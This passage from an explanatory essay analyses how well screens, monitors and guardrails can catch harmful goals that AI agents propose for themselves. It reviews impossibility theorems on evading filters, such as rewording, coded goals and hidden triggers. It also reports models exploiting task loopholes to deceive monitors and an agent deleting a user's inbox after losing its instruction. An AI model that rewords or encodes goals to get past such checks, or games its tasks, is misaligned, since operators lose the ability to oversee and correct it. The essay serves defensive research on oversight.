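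Asking people about goals may also be better than asking them about commands. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Users may reject plans for reasons besides safety, such as disliking the approach. Still, the difference suggests that they actually read plans, and a self-proposed goal is more like a plan than a command.

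If the person approves something the screen refused, the permission should be narrow. In Codex, the user's approval covers one retry of exactly the same action, and the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. Although exact matching is a poor way to block goals, it is sensible for granting exceptions, because a reworded action doesn't match the approval and at worst the agent has to ask again.

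For agents that set their own goals, the count also has to persist between runs. Codex restarts its count each turn. An agent that loses its message history between runs would get a new set of attempts each run, so with three attempts per run, it could try the same bad goal 15 times in five runs. The operator can prevent this by storing the count, the rejected goals and the reasons where the agent can read but not change them.

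## Can any screen on wording withstand rewording?

Keyword lists, embedding thresholds, guard models and judges all miss some rewordings. Better screens might catch them all, or it may be impossible for any screen on wording to do so. The argument that it is impossible has five steps.

1. A goal has indefinitely many wordings.
2. The screen has to decide from the text, with limited computation.
3. The proposer can write and understand wordings whose meaning the screen cannot recover.
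4. So the screen accepts some wording of a forbidden goal.
5. The proposer will find that wording and use it.

The number of wordings English allows proves little by itself, since a list with the single entry "delete" already rejects infinitely many sentences. The operator decides what the screen reads and how long it may compute. What a proposer can write, and whether it will use a wording that passes, are empirical questions about particular models. Only step 4 is supposed to follow by logic, but as it stands it doesn't, because a screen can reject any goal whose meaning it cannot determine. The step needs the further assumption that the screen cannot distinguish the troublesome wordings from wordings of acceptable goals, and so cannot reject the former without also rejecting the latter. Several theorems supply this assumption under important conditions.

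### Goals that no program can judge

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that judging text by its meaning is undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right yes-or-no answer in every case. The argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that any question about what a program computes is undecidable if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Language models read and write programs, so a screen that judges content has to judge programs too.

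Plain sentences can raise the same difficulty. Take the goal "Go through the even numbers from 4 upwards until you find one that is not the sum of two primes, then delete the archive". An agent pursuing it will delete the archive only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Any program could take the place of this search, so a screen that correctly predicted deletion for every goal could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every program, so no such screen is possible.

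A sensible screen would reject this goal without any reasoning about prime numbers. If the conjecture is true, the rejection is a false alarm, but one that nobody would mind. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that some rules force a trade between false alarms and misses. Their result assumes a model that can produce every possible text. If a program can decide which texts a rule forbids, a perfect screen for that rule exists. If no program can, any screen that avoids one kind of error entirely makes infinitely many errors of the other kind.

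The theorem doesn't apply to real goals, however, because they have a maximum length. Only finitely many texts fit within that length, so a table with the right verdict for each would, in principle, be a perfect screen. Nobody could build that table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Glukhov and colleagues have another theorem for texts of limited length. It assumes that the writer and the reader may share a reversible code unknown to the screen, and that the coded version of a forbidden text is forbidden too. Any text might then be a forbidden one in code, so the screen has to allow everything or nothing. The proof works, but its standard is severe, because the mere possibility that a text is in code is enough to rule it out. An operator needs to know how likely a goal is to be in code, and the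 theorem doesn't include probabilities. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede in *Position*, the published version of the paper, that the undecidable cases are edge cases which adversaries may not reliably find. They consider coded text the more practical danger.

### Filters cheaper than the model they guard

The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns filters that read prompts before a language model does. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. Step 4 was missing this assumption. A faster filter that rejected the harmful prompts would have to reject the innocent ones at nearly the same rate.

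The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to set but take at least a certain amount of computing time to solve, even with many machines working in parallel. Nobody has proved that they exist, but cryptographers have several candidates, including some meant to withstand quantum computers.

A companion theorem covers filters that read a model's output. Even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail, because the harm depends on how events turn out in the world, and predicting those events may take longer than any practical filter can run. Both theorems are relevant to self-proposed goals, since a goal is first the output of the proposer and then the input to whatever pursues it.

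It is unclear how far these results apply to an actual agent. The theorem proves only that an unfilterable model exists, and the proof builds one for the purpose. The other main condition, according to lecture notes from MIT (2026), is that the filter be "substantially cheaper than the model it guards". Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes a broader claim, reporting that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

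Ball and colleagues grant that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once looked purely theoretical. They add in the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, including badly behaved ones. This second reply is good for a regulator but weaker for an operator who chooses the proposer and can test it.

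The theory fits self-proposed goals better than chatbots in one respect. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that hold against any filter running in polynomial time (the usual mathematical standard for "efficient"), even one stronger than the model. One of these versions requires the writer of the prompts to share a secret with the model. A stranger would have to collude with a chatbot to do this, but an agent that writes its own goals is both writer and reader, so sharing a secret would be easy. The agent would still need a scheme for using the secret, and no published evidence suggests that agents hide their goals from screens in this way. G1, "Clear out stale archive material so there is more room", is ordinary English that any competent reader understands.

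### Facts missing from the text

A screen can also fail for want of information, and then computing power is no help. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out the limit for any monitor that reads a single record of what a system did. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases the monitor blocks and the share of good cases it lets through. Guessing scores 50%. For every monitor, however capable,

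balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁),

where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of each possible text in good and bad cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any set of texts. It is 0 if good and bad cases produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

Suppose an agent proposes cleanups in many workspaces. In the good cases every file has a copy elsewhere, and in the bad cases some files have none. In the good cases the agent writes "Clear out stale archive material" half the time and "Clear out duplicated archive material" the other half. In the bad cases it writes "stale" 80% of the time and "duplicated", mistakenly, 20%. The distance between these two distributions of wording is 0.3, so no screen that reads only the goal, however sophisticated, can exceed 65% average accuracy across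 good and bad cases. The best such screen blocks "stale" and allows "duplicated", which catches 80% of the bad goals and passes half of the good ones. A screen that could also check which files had copies could get every case right.

Xu's experiments suggest that monitors also fail to use much of the information they have. Nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether an assistant had given a customer somebody else's data. In the easiest cases, the value was clearly the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, while the models averaged 60.9%. In a comparison of instructions, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

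Six models also received the customer's true stored value. They averaged 68.2% with no rule for using it and made no mistakes with an explicit rule for comparing the two values. Xu found no relation between the nine models' general capability and how much signal they failed to use, but a sample that small would reveal only a very strong relation, and all nine models are now old. For screening goals, the result favors giving a judge the relevant facts and a specific question over simply using a larger judge.

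A screen could instead read the numbers the proposing model computes internally as it writes, but this may not work either. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) shows that, under a common cryptographic assumption, some models could have hidden triggers for bad behavior that no efficient detector can predict. Access to the internal numbers doesn't help, because the model computes them efficiently from its input. Like the theorem about prompt filters, this result shows that such models are possible, not that anyone has an agent like this.

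### Matching the proposer's capability

The theorem about prompt filters assumes the filter is weaker than the model, so an operator could try to avoid its conclusion by using a screen as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to align the screen. An operator who already had a strong model worth trusting could let that model write the goals instead.

Developers keep guard models small to limit expense, because the models run on every message. Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters. Expense matters less when screening goals than when screening chat. If an agent calls its model 500 times while pursuing a goal, one more call to a model of the same size adds 0.2% to the cost. A screen also has a narrower job than the model that proposes goals, and it need not be rewarded for getting tasks done. An operator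 can take the screen from a different developer, which makes the two models less likely to miss the same problems. These measures don't prove the screen trustworthy, but they make it reasonable to trust a model to screen goals without trusting it to choose them.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines the probabilities that several models assign to an output instead of inspecting the output, so the proofs that inspection is hard don't apply to it. The paper offers no way to train safe models, though, and models that share a bad tendency would presumably all assign high probability to the same bad goal.

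Making a screen as capable as the proposer may become harder as proposers improve. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models to exploit loopholes in math tasks and had monitors of three sizes read the models' reasoning. Larger monitors caught more of the cheating, although one with 72 billion parameters did little better than one with 14 billion. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch because their written reasoning was better.

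*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between players with Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. It considers a chain in which each trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks the next. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% in debates, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about hidden roles), 10.0% in finding deliberate flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

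Those figures are discouraging, but they all apply to an opponent that is trying to win. They also vary too much between games to give much idea of the rate for goals, which nobody seems to have measured. The gap between proposer and screen is also partly the operator's choice, since an operator who uses the strongest available model as proposer can use it as the screen too. The gap opens when the operator chooses a cheaper model for the screen or doesn't trust the strongest one to do the screening.

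### A smaller language

English allows indefinitely many wordings of a goal, but an agent can be restricted to templates. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system in which a designer approves templates in advance, such as "Please schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time]". The system rejects anything that fits no template. An agent limited to "List [folder]" and "Compress [folder]" cannot state G0 in any wording.

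Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend the same strategy for whole models. No program can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, so they would have designers build the property in from the start, along with a guarantee that the model always stops after finitely many steps. Amer and colleagues likewise note that if every program a model writes must stop within a number of steps that one can calculate from its text, running the program settles whether it does harm. (One would want to run it somewhere isolated.)

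Templates make a language model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that templates exclude many safe texts and, at the extreme, reduce the model to a lookup table. This is more than an inconvenience for an agent that sets its own goals, because it cannot propose to learn anything that nobody foresaw, and someone must vet each new template.

Vetting each goal separately may not be enough either, because harmless goals can add up to a harmful result. With 20 actions and 50 folders, there are 1,000 possible goals, which one person could check in a few days, but 10¹⁵ sequences of five goals. A restricted language stops rewording, but someone still has to work out what the permitted goals would do.

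### How often the worst case happens

All these impossibility theorems concern the worst case. They prove that some failure exists, but failures may be very rare. For example, the halting problem is undecidable in general, but Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, showed that it is easy to decide for almost all programs in one standard model of a computer. In this model, the machine moves along a tape that has an end. Nearly all large programs soon run off that end, which a quick check can detect.

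That result gives little reason to trust a screen on wording. The proof fails if the tape has no end, and Hamkins and Miasnikov compare the easy programs to C++ files with syntax errors, which far outnumber the files that work. *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (2014) cites a stricter standard, under which the share of easy programs must approach 100% exponentially fast, and the question is then undecidable again. Most random strings of words are gibberish, so a screen could judge nearly all of them correctly and still be wrong about every goal that an agent would actually write.

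It is therefore more useful to average over the goals a particular agent writes. Amer and colleagues prove that, whatever the probabilities of different texts, some finite set of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. A screen that accepts only the permitted members of that set lets through no forbidden goals and wrongly rejects fewer than one text in 1,000. The proof doesn't provide the set, and someone would have to label its members. The probabilities also change when the model does, for instance after training that rewards accepted goals.

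Amer and colleagues also give a formula for a proposer that is trying to get through. If a share α of uses involve such an adversary, which succeeds with probability σ and then causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ.

Suppose that one goal in 1,000 comes from a proposer trying to delete the archive, and that it succeeds half the time. The operator should expect to lose an archive about once every 2,000 goals, however accurate the screen is on ordinary goals. A better screen that lets the proposer succeed only one time in 20 is still imperfect, but it is clearly worth having because it reduces the expected loss to one archive every 20,000 goals.

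People who build safeguards tend to accept that no screen will catch every rewording. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers a model's internal state away from unsafe regions, disclaims any worst-case guarantee because finite safety data can't cover every possible text, but it still defends the method as useful. The evidence about existing filters fits that view. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used formal verification, which proves properties mathematically instead of sampling cases, and found gaps in every guardrail classifier it tested. However, the gaps are in the models' internal representations, and some may not correspond to any sentence a person would write. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that giving filters more computation reduced harmful outputs, but the rate leveled off above zero. They identified harm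 by keywords, so the remaining rate may partly reflect their measure.

### Whether the proposer will use the gap

A rewording that would pass the screen does no damage if the agent never writes it. An agent that drops a goal after the first rejection gives the screen only one chance to miss it, and coding agents already stop or change course after many refusals. Even partial restraint makes an imperfect screen more effective, although an operator who could count on full restraint would hardly need a screen. If an agent rewords one rejected goal in ten, and the screen misses one in ten of those rewordings, only one rejected goal in 100 gets through.

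If nothing restrains it, even an agent that rewords its goals only by chance can eventually produce an ordinary wording that a weak screen misses. The cryptographic proofs depend on a kind of wording that a writer has to construct on purpose and that would almost never arise by chance.

So all five steps are hard to establish for any one kind of wording. The theorems support the claim that a screen that uses less computation will accept some deliberately hidden goals, but there is little evidence that agents write such goals. There is good evidence that agents write ordinary rewordings like G1 and that guard models often change their verdicts in response, but the theorems don't rule out a better screen that understands these rewordings.

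The argument is strongest where the screen lacks facts. G1 states the same goal as G0 only because of what this workspace contains, so a screen that reads only the wording must either reject G1 in every workspace, including those where it is harmless, or accept it in every workspace, including those where it destroys the only copy. More computation would not help, and the argument does not depend on cryptography. If the proposer is more capable than the screen and determined to get a goal through, the operator has no general guarantee that the screen will catch it, even when the wording contains all the relevant facts.

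The conclusion rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often a screen will miss. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule defined by meaning or effect should state how many errors are tolerable, in what use and against what adversary. For the archive, the rule might allow at most one miss per 1,000 proposed deletions, from an agent that gets three attempts and has no reason to hide what it is doing.

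## Screening what a goal would bring about

A screen can translate a goal into a standard form, or predict what pursuing it would do, and judge the result instead of the original wording. This removes errors caused by wording only if the translation or prediction doesn't also depend on the wording.

That condition is hard to meet because a language model usually does the translating or predicting. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 600 requests, varying how alarming the wording was separately from how harmful an answer would be. When the wording didn't match the harm, every model answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B answered 22% of the harmful requests in mild language and refused 43% of the harmless ones in alarming language. Gemma 3 12B answered 69% and refused 18%.

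Wu and colleagues then trained two small models on 4,000 examples of reasoning through consequences before answering. This worked slightly better than training on ordinary safety reasoning about the same requests. On separate tests, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 18.6% of unsafe requests, compared with 22.1%, and answered 70.6% of alarming but harmless ones, compared with 68.4%. Both models are old and small, but operators often choose small models for screening.

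### A canonical form

A canonical form is a standard, restricted way of writing a goal. A language model translates each proposal into it, and the screen compares the resulting entries instead of the original sentences. For the archive, an entry might have four fields.

| Goal | Action | Object | Extent | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0: delete the old project files | Delete | Project files in the archive | All | No |
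| G1: clear out stale archive material | Delete | Project files in the archive | All | No |
| G2: halve the archive | Not stated | Archive | Half, by size | Unknown |
| G5: compress the old project files | Compress | Project files in the archive | All | Yes, if lossless |

G0 and G1 now have the same entry, so an exact match catches the rewording. G5 has a different entry, so it doesn't match. G2's entry has gaps, so the screen can't classify it yet, whereas an embedding comparison would have returned a similarity score despite them.

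R-Diverse uses the same idea when it translates math problems into code, but nobody seems to have tested a canonical form as a safety screen for an agent's goals. The best evidence on the translation step comes from robotics, where researchers turn instructions into linear temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express a rule like "always, every project file has a readable copy". Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same sequences of events satisfy them. A program can check this, so a screen can determine whether two goals are the same if both are translated correctly.

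For *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built a test of 5,900 pairs of English sentences and linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas. They generated formulas at random, turned them into stilted English by fixed rules, and had three language models paraphrase the results. The best translator, Claude Opus 4.7, got 68% right, or 69% with examples in its prompt. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but sentence length mattered much less.

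The paraphrases kept placeholder names such as "prop_1" unchanged, so this test did not require a model to recognize that "clear out" means "delete". Models succeeded 48% of the time in a version about a robot moving between colored regions, where they also had to connect words to places. Some of the errors in the main test came from faulty paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten points.

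Newer models do better, especially when the vocabulary is small. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested 599 paraphrased commands for a mine rover, using formulas built from 36 fixed statements about places and actions. Claude Opus 5.5 translated 97.2% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 96.2%. A small classifier trained for the task reached 95.4% and took 0.06 seconds per command on an old laptop. Claude Opus 5.5 got only 74.0% right on complex formulas drawn from the material of Bayat and colleagues. An agent that looks after one archive is probably closer to the rover, because it needs few kinds of action and its folders have known names.

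If the screen translates both G0 and G1 automatically, both translations usually have to be right for the entries to match. If errors are independent, a translator that is right 97.2% of the time would match 94.5% of rewordings, and one that is right 74% of the time would match 55%. The operator can remove one of these two sources of error by checking the entry for G0 when rejecting that goal. In Bayat and colleagues' system, fixed rules turn each formula back into English for the user to confirm, which would help with this check.

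The classifier that Schön and colleagues trained never writes an invalid formula, because it only chooses among listed answers to set questions. It therefore can't express anything its designers left out. Schön and colleagues state the limit as

accuracy = P(E) × P(correct | E),

where E means that the translator is able to express the intended formula. If the form covers 95% of an agent's goals and the translator handles 97% of those correctly, it gets 92% right overall. The remaining goals may still receive entries that look valid. The four fields above have no place for a destination, so "Copy the payroll to the backup server" and "Copy the payroll to a public website" would get the same entry. A screen needs an "other" option that sends such goals for closer review.

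A translator can also ask for help when it is unsure. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses 200 labeled examples to calibrate when to ask. With accuracy targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, it translated 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2% of instructions correctly and asked for help less than 0.4% of the time. The test instructions came from the same collection as the calibration examples. The calibration would become less reliable for an agent that keeps inventing new kinds of goals, because its goals would gradually become less like the examples.

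A goal's wording can cause the language model that translates it to make a mistake without lowering the model's confidence. For example, the model might record "Retire superseded material" as a move instead of a deletion and mark it reversible. It is safer to have the model fill in only the action and the object, and to use an ordinary program to check which files the goal covers and whether they have copies elsewhere.

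### A store of reasons

The second design stores each rejected goal with the condition it would break. For G0, the condition is the earlier test for an honest revision, that anyone who needs a project file must still be able to open it. A judge checks every later proposal against all the recorded conditions. As before, G1 fails and a lossless G5 passes. For G2, the judge has to ask how the agent plans to halve the archive.

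The condition also covers goals that don't resemble G0 in wording or canonical form, such as moving the archive to a folder that empties automatically every night. The store can therefore stay short. But a condition such as "Leave the archive alone" would be too broad, because it would also block G5.

This design is only a proposal. The most similar published design is the memory in the Auton framework, which Cao and colleagues describe without reporting any experiments. After a failed task, a separate agent works out the cause and writes a short "lesson", which the system stores and retrieves by embedding similarity when a similar task comes up. Retrieved lessons are added to the agent's own prompt, so they can influence its choices but don't block anything. Embedding retrieval could also miss the condition about the archive when the new goal mentions only temporary folders. A screen with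 a few dozen conditions can avoid this by having the judge read them all each time.

### Predicting what a plan would do

To apply a condition on outcomes, the screen needs information about what the agent would do. It can return G2 with a request for a plan and judge the plan instead. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a planner that simulates each candidate action for a set number of steps and discards any predicted to break a safety condition at any point. If none remain, it defers. Given G2 and the condition about readable copies, such a planner would discard deletion and keep compression. If the archive held only video that compresses badly, it would have to defer.

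*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that operate computers, uses a language model as the predictor. It addresses actions that look reasonable but cause harm later, such as cleaning up logs that an auditor will need. The system works in four steps.

1. The predictor receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the current plan, recent steps and a list of written policies.
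2. It describes the immediate effect and the likely long-term effect in words.
3. It lists the policies that these effects would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. If every candidate action scores above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan.

Chen and colleagues don't have the model simulate many steps in sequence, because they consider this unreliable in a changing environment. They report safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks. But every case in one benchmark is an attack that they classify as a short-term risk, so the result gives less evidence about delayed harm.

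Nine months later, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provided a more critical test by comparing agents with and without predictions. In the strictest version, a gate blocked any action with a bad predicted outcome until the agent revised it. The first four columns of numbers are scores out of 100 on office-style computer work. The last two are the percentages of household tasks that agents were confirmed to have completed safely.

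| Model | Safety, no gate | Safety, gate | Completion, no gate | Completion, gate | Safe household success, no gate | Safe household success, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

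The gate raised the safety score of all four models on computer work, the setting closer to the archive. In the household setting, safe success fell for three of the four. The gate also used about 6.3 times as many tokens on computer work and 3.2 times as many in the household setting. When the agents could choose whether to consult the predictor and could ignore it, the safety score on computer work fell for two models and rose slightly for the other two.

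Several predictors caught noticeably fewer risks beyond the first step. This is a serious weakness for judging goals, because the harm in a plan such as "list the files, move them, empty the temporary folder" comes at the end. A model could also have high overall accuracy while missing many of the risky actions, because most recorded actions were harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also reversed the predictions, so that safe actions appeared risky and risky ones safe. Qwen3.5-27B's completion score fell to 13.7. Because the agent got almost nothing done, it broke few rules, and its safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the real predictions.

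An alternative to prediction is to run the action in an isolated copy of the system and inspect the result. With this method Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, no better than with predictions. Each check covered only one action, and violations still occurred later in the run. For the archive, it would be better to run the whole plan on a copy and count the files that can no longer be opened. That works for files, but an agent can't test sending an email to a customer this way.

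Choosing among several plans adds another risk. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If an agent writes ten plans for halving the archive and takes the one with the best forecast, it may pick the one whose forecast is most wrong.

### Goals approved in advance

The third design accepts a goal only if it meets certain conditions. The conditions for automatic adoption in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* would apply to the archive as follows.

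| Condition | G0 and G1 | G2 | G5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's existing goals | Yes, if it manages disk space | Yes, if it manages disk space | Yes, if it manages disk space |
| No added permissions | Yes, if it can already delete files | Depends on the plan | Yes, if it can already change files |
| Measurable success | Yes, space freed | Yes, archive size | Yes, space freed |
| Limit on time or budget | Easy to add | Easy to add | Easy to add |
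| Reversible | No | Unknown | Yes, if lossless |
| Result | Owner decides | Owner decides | Adopted automatically |

Rewording G1 doesn't get it past the screen, because none of the tests depends on its wording. But an agent that already has permission to delete files passes every test except reversibility, so the archive's safety depends on that test alone. The operator can make the test more dependable by having the system keep deleted files for a month. The deletion would then be reversible, but it would free no space until the month was over, unless the system kept the files on another disk.

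In the proposal, a separate policy engine outside the agent's control denies any request that its rules don't allow, that no rule covers, or for which the evaluator's result is uncertain. When the agent has nothing to do, it may set itself only goals such as organizing its memory, repeating failed tasks and testing itself for errors, within its current mission and budget. The paper reports no implementation, so nobody knows how often owners would have to decide or how many harmful goals would pass.

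Like approved templates, such a narrow list rules out useful goals that nobody foresaw, such as finding out why the disk fills up so fast. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) suggest a less restrictive option, in which an agent could explore within a small distance of behavior already known to be safe, with a budget for how much may change at each step. Applying this to goals in plain language requires a way to measure the distance between two goals. For complex settings, Sheth and colleagues suggest using language-model judges, which could bring back errors caused by wording.

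### Limits on the actions themselves

The last design lets the agent hold any goal but restricts its actions. One way to do this is policy projection, Cao and colleagues' method of giving forbidden actions zero probability. The framework would apply it while the model writes a command, ruling out any next token that leads to a forbidden command.

Suppose a rule bars any program from removing a project file unless a verified copy exists. An agent pursuing G0 or G1 could not delete the files, however it worded the goal. An agent pursuing G2 could use only methods that preserve the files, so nobody would have to decide in advance what "halve" means. G5 would succeed if the rule counted a tested compressed file as a copy.

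Checking commands as the model writes them is still a check on text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, points out that a routine-looking command to run a setup script can authorize anything in the script. A rule that the file system enforces when a file would disappear doesn't have this weakness. Ordinary file permissions, which operators have used for decades, work this way. Policy projection for language-model agents, by contrast, is a proposal, and Cao and colleagues report no tests of it.

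External limits also still work when an agent loses its instructions. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that had been told to ask before acting on a user's email. The software dropped that instruction when it shortened the agent's working memory, and the agent began deleting the inbox. A rule in the mail server would still have applied. But such a rule protects only what its author thought to protect, and it doesn't stop goals that waste money or annoy people by permitted means.

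### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues argue that researchers should deal with these problems before anyone deploys open-ended agents on a large scale. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable to an observer. Let M_t be what the observer has learned by time t, A a later product of the system, and L the error in predicting it. Novelty then means that for any later time t′ there is a still later time t* with

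E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)].

An observer that stops learning at time t will therefore always encounter something harder to predict later. If the observer is a screen tested on this month's goals, its measured error rates will become less and less reliable as estimates of its errors on the goals the agent proposes over the next year.

This is a good argument for continued testing, but unpredictable goals aren't necessarily harmful. For example, an agent could keep proving surprising theorems without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that the formula for novelty doesn't by itself show that a system will become misaligned.

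They also argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They cite OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. The example shows growth outpacing safety work, but it doesn't prove the trade-off is unavoidable. Compared with a keyword list, a screen that caught G1 without blocking G5 would improve safety and allow more variety, with little loss of speed.

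Critics object that safety mechanisms for such systems may be ineffective or too restrictive, and that caution could delay valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly, and that finding risks early may prevent harsher regulation later. How much caution is needed also depends on what the agent can affect, so they accept more freedom in games or art than in medicine or robotics. By that standard, an agent that can reach the only copy of an archive needs effective limits before it starts choosing goals, while one working on a disposable copy can start sooner.

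### The cost of human review

A more practical reply to Sheth and colleagues is that automatic screens can settle the clear cases and people can review the rest. They also recommend using monitors that are cheap to run to check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable reviewers. The industry is moving the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only uncertain or higher-impact actions sent to a person, and that Perplexity and Anthropic name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

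Reviewers can still face many doubtful goals. The screen from the first worked example flagged 114 of 1,000 goals, 98 of them harmless. Reviewing all 114 at two minutes each would take nearly four hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless.

Besides taking up time, more review requests make reviewers less attentive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a screen which asks for human review more often can therefore be less safe. Suppose one screen sends a person 30 goals, 14 of them bad, and the person stops 90% of the bad ones. A more cautious screen sends 300 goals, 19 of them bad, but the tired reviewer stops only half of the bad ones. On average, the reviewer stops 12.6 bad goals with the first screen and 9.5 with the second. With these invented figures, the cautious screen would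 prevent more bad goals only if the reviewer still stopped more than about two-thirds of them. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, refusals of a dangerous command fell as a session went on, which suggests that attention can decline steeply.

Reviewers may also stop forming their own view of the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes people coming to trust automated output too much and eventually losing the skills to check it. AutoRT's operators had some protection against this because they had to carry out the doubtful tasks themselves by remote control. A person who only clicks "approve" has less reason to think about what will happen.

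Reviewers also need informative approval requests. In the study of file problems, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to approve G1 should therefore include the result of a trial run, such as "removes the only copy of 2,310 files", which a busy person can judge in a few seconds.
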